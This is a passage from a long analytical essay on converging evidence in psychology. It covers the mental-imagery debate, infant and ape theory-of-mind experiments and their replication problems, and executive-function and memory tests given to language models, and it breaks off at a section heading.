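A picture theorist can still explain Slezak's result by supposing that a turned image fades before the person can recognise it. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that such an adjustment is always possible. A code does nothing until some process acts on it, so experiments can only test a code and a process together. A wrong code can therefore still fit the results if it is paired with a suitable process.

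Anderson's proof describes a mind in three steps. Encoding turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation *T* turns one representation into another, and a decision process *D* turns a representation into a response. Suppose a model of this kind uses pictures and predicts everything people do. Now suppose that a rule *f* translates every possible picture into its own description, without losing any distinctions, and that *f*⁻¹ translates it back. A second model can then encode each stimulus as the description of the first model's picture. Its transformation translates the description into a picture, applies *T*, and translates the result back into a description. If *T* turns picture *P* into picture *Q*, the second model's transformation, *T\**, gives

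*T\**(*f*(*P*)) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*f*(*P*)))) = *f*(*T*(*P*)) = *f*(*Q*)

The second model therefore passes through a matching state at every step. Its decision process translates the final description into a picture and applies *D*, so it gives the same response. If corresponding steps take the same time, the response times are also the same.

The proof only guarantees that some mimic exists, and there may be a much simpler one than this second model, which seems to rely on hidden pictures. Anderson gives the example of deciding whether a tilted R is normal or mirror-reversed. A picture model might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, rotate the grid a little at a time until it is upright, and compare it with a stored R. A description model might list six line segments, their lengths and the angles between them, along with one number for the tilt of the whole letter. To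 rotate the letter, it changes only that number.

Suppose both models work in steps of 10 degrees and each step takes a sixth of a second, which matches the average speed Shepard and Metzler measured. Either model then needs twelve steps, or two seconds, to rotate a letter tilted by 120 degrees. The small steps are an added assumption in both models, because a computer can change a number to its final value, or rotate a picture stored as a grid by any angle, in one operation. Anderson seems right that the steps are no more arbitrary for the number than for the picture.

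As Anderson noted, the problem resembles the one with serial and parallel memory search. He still thought research was worthwhile, because most models, whatever code they use, will make wrong predictions, and experiments can eliminate them. He also thought that simplicity and efficiency might help to decide whether people use one code for everything or separate codes for words and pictures, though not what those codes are like. For example, a description model would be implausible if it could match a picture model only by working needlessly slowly on some material. He thought that only decisive physiological data might settle the nature of the code, and he doubted that these would arrive soon.

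### Evidence from the visual cortex

Kosslyn looked for physiological data in *area 17*, the primary visual cortex. It is organised like a map of the retina, with neighbouring points on the retina sending signals to neighbouring points in the cortex. Kosslyn argues in *Mental Images and the Brain* that early visual cortex supports depictive representations when people see, so if it also contributes when they imagine, that is strong evidence that imagery does not rely only on the kind of representation that underlies language.

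Kosslyn, Pascual-Leone and colleagues (1999) tested this with two techniques in *The Role of Area 17 in Visual Imagery*. In the first, participants closed their eyes and compared sets of stripes from memory, for example by their length, while a PET scanner measured blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Area 17 was active. By itself this is weak evidence, because the activity could be a by-product, like the heat a computer gives off when it works hard. In the second, the researchers applied repeated magnetic pulses before the task to disrupt activity in the part of the cortex that includes area 17. Participants then did worse than after a sham treatment, both when they imagined the stripes and when they looked at them.

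The magnetic stimulation experiment is a good converging operation against the by-product explanation, but it does not answer Pylyshyn's objection. He accepted that imagery and vision may share some mechanisms, but argued that this does not settle what form the representation takes. A person might well need visual cortex to draw on knowledge of what stripes look like. The experiment also measured how well people compared stripes, so it cannot show what produces the timing in the scanning experiments.

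An earlier study by Kosslyn's group addressed the question of form more directly. Activity was stronger towards the back of the visual cortex when people imagined something small, and further forward when they imagined something large. Seeing small and large objects has similar effects. Pylyshyn objected that the larger images were in a different place, whereas the picture theory requires them to take up more space. The theory holds that details are easier to make out in a large image because the inner display is bigger, and a change of place does not explain this. He also pointed out that most brain-imaging studies up to then had found activity only in later visual areas, which are less map-like.

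Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge was at best an incomplete explanation of the imagery results, and that knowledge about the brain was crucial for settling the debate. In *Is the "imagery debate" over?* Pylyshyn still saw little reason to think that brain data could be used to choose between the theories. His objection seems right for the evidence from image size, because a map-like area can be active even if its layout isn't what makes scanning slow.

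It is also unclear whether the evidence from stripes applies to rotation. *Varieties of imagery and perception*, published in 2025, cites studies in which mental rotation increased blood flow in the parietal lobes, which suggests that rotation relies on spatial processing. If "imagery" covers several abilities, experiments on different abilities may agree less than they appear to.

### When imagery and perception come apart

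Patients with brain damage provide a different kind of test. Martha Farah and colleagues described a woman who developed tunnel vision after surgeons removed the occipital lobe, which processes vision, on one side of her brain. Her mental images narrowed too, as one would expect if seeing and imagining share a display. But Pylyshyn noted that she had had nearly a year to learn how the world now looked to her, and could have drawn on that knowledge when researchers asked her to imagine something.

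The patient known as M.X., by contrast, lost the ability to form visual images but, according to the Aphantasia Network's *Mental Rotation Tasks*, did normally on tests of visual perception. This shows that seeing does not depend on being able to summon images, but we can learn little from it about the form of those images. M.X. might have had an intact display and lost the means of putting anything on it. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis held that both similarities and differences between imagery and perception were consistent with their view. If so, neither patients who lose both abilities nor patients like M.X. provide much of a test of it. Pylyshyn's account is just as flexible, since it can explain the loss of both by what the patient knew.

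### Rotation without pictures

M.X. had *aphantasia*, the inability to form voluntary mental images, which some people have from birth. If mental rotation requires a visible inner picture, people with aphantasia should find it very difficult. But *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?* recounts a 2010 study in which M.X. was about as accurate as the comparison group, though he was almost 40% slower and his times did not rise in a perfectly straight line with the angle.

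Later studies found much the same in larger groups. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that people with aphantasia were at least as accurate as other people, but usually slower. Some participants use strategies that do not involve pictures. In one that Nautilus describes in *When Logic Beats Imagination*, they reason that if a stick figure has its back to you, its right hand is on the same side as yours. People who visualised gave more fast but wrong answers. Response times rose with the angle in both groups, even though most people with aphantasia reported using such rules.

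This evidence supports part of Pylyshyn's case. Shepard and Metzler's participants said that they turned an object in their minds, and their response times fitted that report, but people who experience no such turning can produce similar times. Response times that rise with the angle of rotation are therefore not a reliable sign of a conscious picture. People who do have images may still solve the task by rotating them, and people with aphantasia may get a similar result in another way.

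People with aphantasia might also have images without being aware of them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*, a 2025 paper, discusses experiments in which participants answered questions from memory, such as whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Those with aphantasia were as accurate as others but slower, except on questions about spatial layout. One explanation is that they formed images but lacked conscious access to them. The paper also describes a person with aphantasia who did as well as others on a visual memory task until it required great precision. This is consistent with using a non-visual strategy that works only when the task is easy enough. While both explanations remain possible, researchers cannot assume that people with aphantasia have no images.

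More recent work suggests that visual imagery can interfere with reasoning. Le Clézio, Delem and colleagues (2026), in *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?*, gave people abstract reasoning problems with visual, spatial or neutral content. Typical imagers were slower on the visual problems, and this effect was smaller in people with aphantasia, particularly those with no imagery at all. The result suggests that imagery affects how people think, since tacit knowledge of how long seeing takes does not obviously explain why visual content should slow reasoning down. But visual details could be just as distracting in a description as in a picture, so the result does not show whether images are coded as pictures or as descriptions.

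### What the agreement settled

Slezak (2002), in *What Happened to the Imagery Debate?*, concluded that there had been no progress at all, and added that tacit knowledge was only a hint of where to look for a theory, not a theory itself. That conclusion is too harsh on the experiments, which established that response times rise in an orderly way with angle and distance, and that the visual cortex contributes to at least one imagery task. The claim that imagery never uses visual machinery would now be hard to defend.

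Slezak has a point about the form of mental images, though. The experiments differed in many ways, but few of them tested a picture theory against a description theory that made different predictions, so their agreement supported both kinds of theory. Anderson's argument suggests that this was not just poor planning, since a theorist who is free to choose the process can usually construct a description theory that makes the same predictions as a picture theory.

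Pylyshyn's objection is easier to test than the form of the code because it is about what knowledge can do. People with aphantasia who see normally know how long it takes to look across a map. Researchers could ask them to learn the map of Kosslyn's island and press a button when a speck would have reached the second place. If their times rose with distance as steadily as those of the original eleven students, knowledge would be enough to produce the scanning result. If they could not reproduce the pattern, the tacit-knowledge explanation would be weakened, though what they lacked might still be something other than a picture.

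## Infants and chimpanzees: testing for an understanding of other minds without language

The adults in the imagery experiments could follow instructions and describe what they had done, even if their descriptions settled little. Infants and chimpanzees can do neither, so researchers have to rely on where the subjects look, what they reach for and which piece of food they go after. This makes any one result harder to interpret.

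Much of this research concerns *theory of mind*, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to oneself and others, and to use them to predict or explain behaviour. In 1978, the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Psychologists later asked the same question about infants, and came to rely on agreement between different kinds of experiment for both groups.

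### The false-belief task

The usual test of theory of mind checks whether someone understands that another person can be wrong. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, describes the best-known version, which uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child then has to say where Sally will think the marble is, and the right answer is the basket.

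The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer correctly by saying where the marble was, without considering what Sally believes. Children usually begin to pass at about age four. Researchers have also given the story to language models as text.

A three-year-old who points to the box may not understand false beliefs, or she may have lost track of the story, misunderstood the word "think", or been unable to resist pointing to where she knows the marble is. Following the story, understanding the word and resisting that urge are *auxiliary demands*, things a task requires besides the ability it is meant to test. Infants and apes cannot understand the question, so researchers show them a similar scene and record what they do spontaneously. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that such tasks demand very little, so they can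 reveal abilities that a spoken test would miss.

The drawback of not asking the infant anything is that the researcher has to guess what her behaviour is a response to. A longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and infant experiments rarely distinguish between these, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). For participants who cannot report what they perceive, *Converging operations revisited* (Proffitt and Bertenthal, 1990) recommended using converging operations until only one plausible explanation of the behaviour is left. Knowing how the ability works in adults and how it develops rules out some explanations, but Proffitt and Bertenthal warned that this knowledge cannot identify a single one.

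### Three methods that seemed to agree

In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds seemed to understand false beliefs. They used the *violation-of-expectation* method, which relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect. The infants looked longer when a person searched in a place that did not match her belief, even when that belief was false.

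In 2007, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra tested whether two-year-olds would look at the place where a person was about to reach before she reached, a method called *anticipatory looking*. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the films the children watched in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. A woman watches from behind a panel with two windows, each above a closed box. A bear puppet puts a ball in one of the boxes, the windows light up with a sound, and the woman reaches through the window above the ball. Each child saw this happen once on each side, and the analysis included only children who, the second time, looked at the correct window before the woman reached.

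The test film came in two versions. In one, the woman sees the bear put the ball in the left box and then move it to the right one. She turns away at the sound of a phone, and the bear leaves with the ball. In the other, she sees the bear put the ball in the left box, then turns away. While she is turned away, the bear moves the ball to the right box and then removes it. She should therefore reach to the right in the first version and to the left in the second.

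The two versions are converging operations on a small scale. A child who looks where the ball was last will look to the right in both, and a child who looks where it was first will look to the left in both, so neither habit gives the correct answer in both versions. The bear has taken the ball away by the end, so its real location cannot draw the child's gaze to either side. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and analysed 20, ten for each version. Most of those 20 looked at the correct window.

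David Buttelmann, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello reported a third kind of evidence in 2009. In their study, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to open an empty box after the toy it once held had been moved to another box. If the adult hadn't seen the move, the infants tended to help by going to the box that now held the toy. If the adult had seen it, they tended to help open the empty box, as though the adult must have some other reason for opening it.

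The linking assumptions are quite different. The first experiment relies on the assumption that infants look longer when surprised, the second that they look where they expect something to happen, and the third that they help people get what they want. Many researchers found the agreement between the results persuasive. A multi-laboratory study in Zimmer's (2025) dissertation, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, describes the early results as "a rich body of coherent and convergent evidence". The early results led to new theories that basic forms of theory of mind develop years before children can pass the Sally-Anne task.

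### When other laboratories repeated the experiments

Kampis and colleagues, including two researchers from the original study, repeated the 2007 experiment in Copenhagen and Budapest with 160 two-year-olds. They used the original films almost unchanged and fixed their analysis in advance. After exclusions for inattention, procedural errors and missing looks, 90 children remained. Before the test, when the children only had to expect the woman to reach for a ball she could locate, 49 of them (54%) looked at the correct window. Only 22 of those 49 did so during the test, which is no better than guessing.

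This does not show that two-year-olds lack an understanding of false beliefs. The children did not reliably look ahead even when nobody's belief was false, so the films failed to produce the behaviour the test relied on. Kampis and colleagues mention another study in which adults also failed to look at the correct place in one false-belief condition. Those adults surely knew where the person would go, so gaze can be a poor measure of what someone expects.

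The original study may have had the same weakness. Of the 31 children who could be scored, 20 looked at the correct window before the test. If the children had been looking at random, 20 or more would have looked at the correct window about 7% of the time. The 20 children selected may therefore not have been predicting what the woman would do.

Results from other methods were also hard to replicate. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected 65 published and unpublished studies and sorted them by whether they reproduced the original effects. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes for every method.

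Some of the successes may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Powell and colleagues note that infants could pass some tasks by tracking only whether a person knows something or is ignorant of it. An infant might realise that a woman didn't see the ball move, and so not know where to expect her to go, without representing her belief that it is still in the left box. In some studies, participants looked at the correct place when the person had a true belief and at random when the belief was false, as one would expect if they distinguished only knowledge from ignorance.

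ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that included both supporters and critics of the early findings, therefore began with the simpler distinction. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, tested by 47 laboratories. In the cartoon they watched, one character chases another through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The chased character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all this or misses it, then enters the tunnel. For four seconds, viewers can look towards the exit where they expect the chaser to appear.

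Adults did as predicted. According to the fitted model in Zimmer's dissertation, about 58% of the time they spent looking at either exit was on the one beside the hidden character when the chaser knew where the character was, and about 38% when the chaser did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, at about 56% and 66% respectively. This difference was probably real, since the data were about 21 times as likely under a model with a difference as under one without. For the first look alone, the evidence of a difference was weak.

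Toddlers looked ahead correctly in the practice films, so this failure is more informative than the one in Copenhagen and Budapest. It counts against the claim that two-year-olds spontaneously predict what others will do from what those others know, at least in this task. But nobody predicted the reversal, and it is hard to explain. The chaser was away for longer in the film where it missed the hiding, so toddlers may have reacted to that difference instead of to what the chaser knew. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to reveal it. The study also did not test false beliefs, which the collaboration had planned to study later.

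### How chance results can agree

If researchers run many small studies and publish mainly the successes, three methods can all give misleading results in the same direction, even without a shared artefact.

Suppose infants look left or right at random. In a study of 20 infants, there is about a 2% chance that 15 or more will look at the correct side, which researchers would normally count as significant. Researchers must also decide whether to use the first look or total looking time, and which inattentive infants to exclude. If they make these choices after seeing the data, the chance of a false success could rise to, say, 10%.

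Suppose 20 laboratories try each of three paradigms, each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and journals publish only the successes. The chance that a paradigm has at least one published success is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88. The chance that all three do is 0.88³ = 0.68. On average, the journals would contain six successes and none of the 54 failures.

A reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 that infants have the ability, and does not know about the failures, will be far too impressed. Suppose a single study has a 0.8 chance of success if the ability is real. One success from each paradigm then appears to raise the probability to

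0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.1³) = 0.998

But with 20 attempts at each paradigm, a real ability would almost certainly produce at least one success in each, and without the ability this would still happen with probability 0.68. Knowing only that each paradigm has a published success should therefore raise the probability that the ability is real to just 1 / (1 + 0.68) = 0.60. The independence of the paradigms in this example helps little because a published success is almost as likely without the ability as with it.

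Small samples also exaggerate real effects. If infants chose the correct side 60% of the time, only about one in eight studies of 20 infants would find at least 15 choosing correctly. Those would be the published studies, and they would all report that at least 75% of infants chose correctly.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the early research on infants. But Kulke and Rakoczy did find unpublished failures, and the 2007 study was based on 20 children. The agreement between the three methods was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, even though the methods differed greatly.

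### Helpers and hinderers

Research on whether infants prefer helpful characters had a possible confound and a problem with replication. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a wooden shape with eyes, which tried to climb a hill and slid back. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When infants could reach for either character, nearly all chose the helper. Control experiments suggested that the infants were not simply attracted to upward movement.

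*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference talk, describes a 2012 follow-up by Damian Scarf and colleagues. They had noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped, and thought infants might like the bouncing. They made the climber bounce only after being helped, only after being hindered, or both times. Infants preferred whichever character was paired with the bouncing, and split evenly when the climber bounced both times.

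In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with experiments that pitted bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that it mattered whether the climber looked towards its goal. If the climber does not look up the hill, infants may not realise that it wants to reach the top, and so may not see the push as help.

Other researchers had trouble finding the preference that both sides were trying to explain. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for their study, *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, and exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper. A later replication in 37 laboratories also found no significant preference. McMillan and colleagues caution that this null result could be due to the method, the phenomenon itself or even the effects of the pandemic.

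The question is still open. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a preference for helpers in a different story involving a ball, measured by where infants look instead of what they reach for. Looking may be a more sensitive measure, but after so many failures the new result needs replication too.

### Competing for food, and watching King Kong

Chimpanzees did well in experiments that gave them a reason to care what others could see. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues let a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both pieces, but a barrier hid one from the dominant. Subordinates, who usually lose such contests, tended to go for the hidden piece. Later experiments found a similar result when the dominant had not seen the food being hidden. In 2008, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello argued, citing consistent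 results from many different experiments, that chimpanzees have a theory of mind, though probably without an understanding of false beliefs.

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, tested apes' understanding of false beliefs by adapting the anticipatory-looking method used with infants. They showed films to 19 chimpanzees, 15 bonobos and 7 orangutans while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man goes to fetch a stick, and Kong leaves while he is away. As the man returns and walks towards the middle, the apes tended to look first at the haystack where he had last seen Kong. In the other film, Kong hides a stone under one of two boxes.

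Across the two experiments, the apes looked first at the correct place more often than at the wrong one. The individual results were less consistent. The haystack film produced only a trend, and when the same apes watched it again, 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, which could easily be chance. The result was significant when the two showings were combined. In another follow-up, 28 of 41 apes looked at neither haystack, perhaps because they could not look away from Kong.

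Soon afterwards, Bugnyar (2017) highlighted the link with the infant research in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*. At the time, the similarity made both sets of results more credible. The toddler experiment has since failed to replicate, so the ape results have lost some of that support, although a film that fails to hold toddlers' attention may still work with apes.

### The behaviour-reading objection

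Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn have argued that experiments of this kind cannot show that chimpanzees think about minds, however well they replicate. An ape cannot observe what another animal sees or believes. It has to infer this from an observable cue, such as which way the other animal is facing, and then use the inference to predict what that animal will do. But the ape could also use a rule to predict the behaviour directly from the cue. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, a 2024 study, gives the example of a rule that someone will approach an object if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it.

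In the food competition, a subordinate chimpanzee needs only the rule that dominants go for food when nothing stands between them and the food. An ape watching the King Kong films needs only to expect people to search for an object where they last faced it. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman pointed out in 2005 that this second rule could also account for the results of many infant experiments. Infants and apes could learn such rules by watching others, or be born with them.

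This shared confound is unusually broad. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* uses a different measure, but it does not answer the objection, because changing the task from competing to helping does not remove the confound. Call and Tomasello could reply that the single idea "he can see it" explains all the results, whereas a behaviour reader needs several rules. That reply has some force, but a behaviour reader has needed only a few rules so far, and simplicity did not settle the debates about memory search or imagery.

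### The see-through barrier

In 1998 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes built on earlier ideas to propose an experiment that would separate the two explanations. The animal first learns from its own experience whether it can see through an unfamiliar object. It then watches someone else use an object that looks the same. If the other's behaviour looks identical to the animal whether or not the object is see-through, an animal following a rule based only on that behaviour should respond the same way in both cases.

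In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues put this into practice with 47 apes. They built two white cloth barriers that looked the same from a distance, but one was opaque and the other was see-through up close. Each ape spent several minutes in front of one of the barriers while an experimenter moved food and objects behind it. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man sees Kong hide an object in one of two boxes and hurries behind a barrier. While he is there, Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it away. The man comes out and reaches towards the middle, between the boxes.

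An ape that has learned that the barrier is opaque should expect the man to search the first box. An ape that has learned that it is see-through should expect him to know that the object has gone, and so should have no reason to prefer either box. The results roughly matched these predictions. Among the 30 apes that looked at either box, those with experience of the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box, while the others showed no clear preference. The difference between the groups was significant (*p* = 0.033), but the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

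All the apes watched the same film, so the rule that people search where they last faced an object cannot explain the difference. Kano and colleagues acknowledged that a more elaborate rule could. An ape might learn whether the cloth blocks the line between an animal and an object, and then expect people to search wherever they last had an unblocked line to the object.

Henley and Povinelli (2020) developed this reply in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*. They wrote out the ape's supposed reasoning step by step, deleted every step that mentioned seeing, and argued that the remaining steps still gave the right prediction. In their reconstruction, the man heads for the last place Kong put the object. Kong actually takes the object away in the film, but a rule about unblocked lines can easily allow for that.

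Henley and Povinelli also describe an imaginary version of the test with an empty frame instead of a cloth. The ape learns that nothing in the frame blocks its view. The frame then turns edge-on, so the ape can no longer see that it is empty, and a man stands on one side with a banana on the other. The ape could work out that nothing blocks the line from the man to the banana without having any idea of what it is like to see a banana. They argue that using a cloth adds nothing essential to this reasoning.

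The critics are right that the experiment does not require apes to attribute an inner experience to the man. But their rule now has to connect what the ape learned from its own position with what another individual will do from a different one. An ape that could do this for any barrier would understand much of what "seeing" means in practice. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers need a case in which someone can see an object without a straight line of sight to it. Mirrors provide one, and Kano and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which chimpanzees gestured to people in mirrors. A critic could add a rule about mirrors, but each added rule makes the behavioural explanation less attractive.

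Even if apes track what others see, they may not understand beliefs as adult humans do. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have proposed a simpler system that records only where someone last encountered an object. This system would be enough to pass every test in which an object is moved, but it should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is. Kano and colleagues suggest testing apes with a task that involves this kind of mistake.

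### Repeating the study or redesigning it

Using larger samples and publishing failures are the right remedies for the problem with the infant studies, and they showed that several well-known results were unreliable. They would not resolve Povinelli's objection. If 37 laboratories showed the King Kong films to hundreds of apes and found a strong effect, we would know that apes look where the man last saw Kong, but not whether they do so because of what he believes. Finding that out requires a converging operation, which the barrier experiment was meant to provide.

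It makes sense to check first that a result is repeatable, because a clever control is of little use if the effect it is meant to explain doesn't appear reliably, as in the argument over bouncing. But McMillan and colleagues found that larger samples often made measurement problems more obvious without solving them, and they recommend combining measures of infants' behaviour, brain activity and pupil size.

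The barrier experiment needs more apes and a better way to exclude the line-of-sight rule. Its main result comes from 30 animals and appears in only one of two measures. A larger replication will be hard because few apes live where researchers can track their gaze, and most of the apes in the barrier experiment had already watched the 2016 films.

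## Working memory and executive control in language models

Unlike infants and chimpanzees, language models can read instructions, so researchers can give them tests designed for adults with few changes. This makes it easy to collect results from many tests, but not to tell whether the results support one another. De Langis and colleagues illustrated their 2025 proposal with experiments on memory and *executive function*, the processes people use to direct their thinking towards a goal. Psychologists usually distinguish three of these: working memory, attentional control (ignoring distractions and suppressing automatic responses) and cognitive flexibility (changing approach when the situation changes). The team reported its first results in April 2025. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the study from March 2026, added more memory tasks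 and reported some different results.

### Five tasks in April 2025

The 2025 study tested six models from 2024 that anyone can download: a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2. The smaller versions have 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the larger ones have 27 to 72 billion.

The Wisconsin card sorting task tests cognitive flexibility. On each turn, the participant matches a card, such as one showing two red triangles, to one of four others. The participant must infer the matching rule (number, shape or colour) solely from being told whether each choice was correct. After 10 to 15 cards, the rule changes without warning. People typically need about two cards to find the new rule and get 70 to 80% of the cards right.

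The researchers described the cards in words and gave each model 102 of them in one conversation. The models got between 27% and 44% right, while picking one of the three rules at random each time would give about 33%. The models did no better after many cards under one rule than just after a rule change, and their accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

In the flanker task, a test of attentional control, participants see a row of letters and respond only to the middle one, giving one answer for X or C and another for B or V. In BBCBB, the outer letters go with the wrong answer. People get about 95% of such rows right, but they respond more slowly than when all the letters go with the same answer. Models have no comparable reaction time, so the researchers measured accuracy and token probabilities. All six models were nearly perfect when the letters agreed but scored about 40 to 60% when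 they conflicted, roughly what guessing would give.

This may mean that the models have trouble inhibiting a response, but de Langis and colleagues acknowledged that the models might instead have trouble finding the middle of a row. Results on rows with matching letters cannot rule this out, because any letter in those rows gives the right answer.

The other three tasks tested memory. In the forward digit span task, the participant repeats a list of digits, and people manage about seven. In the backward version, which requires working memory, the participant reverses the list, and people manage about five. All the models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but most could reverse only 11 to 20. The last task tests false memory. The participant studies lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and then says which words were on the lists. People wrongly recognise the obvious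 missing word, here "sleep", about 70% of the time. The three larger models almost never did.

De Langis and colleagues concluded that language models have strong memory and weak executive function. But the lists a model is asked to remember stay in its input while it answers, and a person who could look at the list while answering would also do very well. The researchers themselves call the memory comparison with people "inherently flawed".

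### What thirty prompts can check

A language model may answer differently when only the wording or punctuation of a prompt changes. The researchers therefore ran every task with 30 prompts, combining three wordings of the instructions with ten layouts. When Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by at least 10 percentage points on one prompt, there was a 16% chance that another prompt would reverse their order by at least as much.

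Varying the prompt is a good check on reliability, and a result from a single prompt deserves little trust. But 30 wordings of the flanker task are still one paradigm, and a model that cannot find the middle letter will fail all of them, whatever its capacity for executive control.

Paraphrasing can also copy a mistake. In 2026, De Langis and colleagues published their card-sorting instructions along with two paraphrases. All three versions include the same incorrect example of sorting by number, which matches a card showing two yellow triangles to four green triangles (the same shape) instead of two blue crosses (the same number). If the researchers used the prompts as printed, every version misled the models about one of the three rules, and consistent results across the paraphrases would not have revealed the mistake. The mistake cannot fully explain the low scores, because the models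 also did badly with another prompt that had correct examples.

Each of the five tasks in the 2025 study tested a different component. Card sorting tested flexibility, and the flanker task tested attentional control. The low scores on both are consistent with a general weakness in executive function, but the models may have failed the two tasks for unrelated reasons.

### More memory tasks in March 2026

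The 2026 study kept the six models and added three tests of working memory. In the operation span task, the participant checks sums and remembers an item after each one. In the reading span task, the participant judges whether sentences make sense and remembers a word after each. In the *n-back* task, letters appear one at a time, and the participant says whether each matches the one *n* letters earlier. In a 2-back task, for example, the second K in K, B, K is a match.

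| Task | Accuracy of the six models | Approximate human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward span, 50 digits | 0.99–1.00 | 0 |
| Backward span, 15 digits | 0.00–0.83 | 0 |
| Operation span | 0.92–0.99 | 0.53 |
| Reading span | 0.66–0.98 | 0.48 |
| 2-back | 0.68–0.89 | 0.91 |
| 3-back | 0.67–0.85 | 0.75 |

The models exceeded the human figures on nearly all the span tasks, but not on 2-back. The span tasks are different paradigms, so agreement among them is better evidence than agreement among 30 versions of one prompt. But they share a confound, because in all of them the model can still read the items it is supposed to remember. The scores show that the models can retrieve text from their input while doing something else. This is useful, but it is not what a high span shows in a person.

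Qwen2-7B had the highest scores of the six models on 2-back and 3-back, but it almost never reversed 15 digits correctly and was the worst at reading span. If these tasks measured a single ability, one would expect a model that did well on some of them to tend to do well on the others, though six models are too few to establish a pattern.

The small number of models also weakens the study's main negative result. People with better working memory tend to do better on other executive tasks, but the researchers found no such association in the models. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. Such correlations are difficult to study even in people. *Developing a psychological test battery to measure cognition in daily life* notes that tests of attentional control tend to measure differences between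 individuals poorly. *Moving From Bilingual Traits to States* warns that researchers who don't specify how each task uses a process may wrongly take a missing correlation as evidence that the process is not involved.

The study again had only one test of attentional control and one of flexibility. The six models scored 12% to 32% on card sorting when the instructions were adapted from those for people. Another prompt told them to keep using a rule after a correct answer and to switch after a wrong one. A participant who did this would make about two errors after each rule change and score at least 80%, but the models scored 28% to 50%. They apparently could not carry out a simple strategy even when the prompt described it.

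This is less clearly a failure of flexibility. In people, the classic sign of inflexibility is continuing to follow the old rule after it has changed. The 2025 study classified 31 to 50% of all answers as errors of this kind, compared with only 2 to 9% in the 2026 study with the basic prompt. Random choices among the four options would match the previous rule on about a fifth of the cards, so the two studies probably counted these errors differently. In 2026, de Langis and colleagues concluded that the models had not properly learned the rules. If so, their results reveal little about flexibility, because a participant cannot keep following a rule it never learned.

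### Should the models be allowed to reason first?

In 2025, the team excluded step-by-step reasoning because they needed token probabilities at particular points in the answers and wanted a fair comparison with people. People do these tasks quickly, with little time for deliberate thought, so the team argued that models should not deliberate either.

The argument about fairness is not convincing. Time pressure makes people rely on fast, automatic processes, but we cannot assume that a model uses anything similar when it answers directly. The researchers also applied the standard unevenly, since the models could not deliberate but could reread everything. Leaving out reasoning makes sense for testing how well a model answers directly, but it is a poor basis for concluding that models in general lack executive control.

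The 2026 study did include some reasoning models. On flanker rows with conflicting letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 47%, and a version trained to reason scored 91%. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters improved from 64% to 98.5% with reasoning. Reasoning was slow, since the models often wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens about a row of letters that a person handles in half a second.

The improvement fits either explanation of the original failure. Reasoning might help a model ignore the outer letters, but it also lets the model write out the row and count to the middle. Researchers could test which explanation is right by putting brackets around the middle letter. If models without reasoning then did well, their original problem would have been finding the middle letter.

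Reasoning helped less on the other tasks. In card sorting, the reasoning version of Llama was no better than the original. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 47% with the basic prompt, compared with 30% for Qwen2-7B, but Qwen3-8B is also newer, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Many attempts had not finished after 30,000 tokens. On the two working-memory tasks tested with reasoning, some models improved and others got stuck repeating themselves. None of these reasoning models had more than 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

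### Did the models understand the n-back task?

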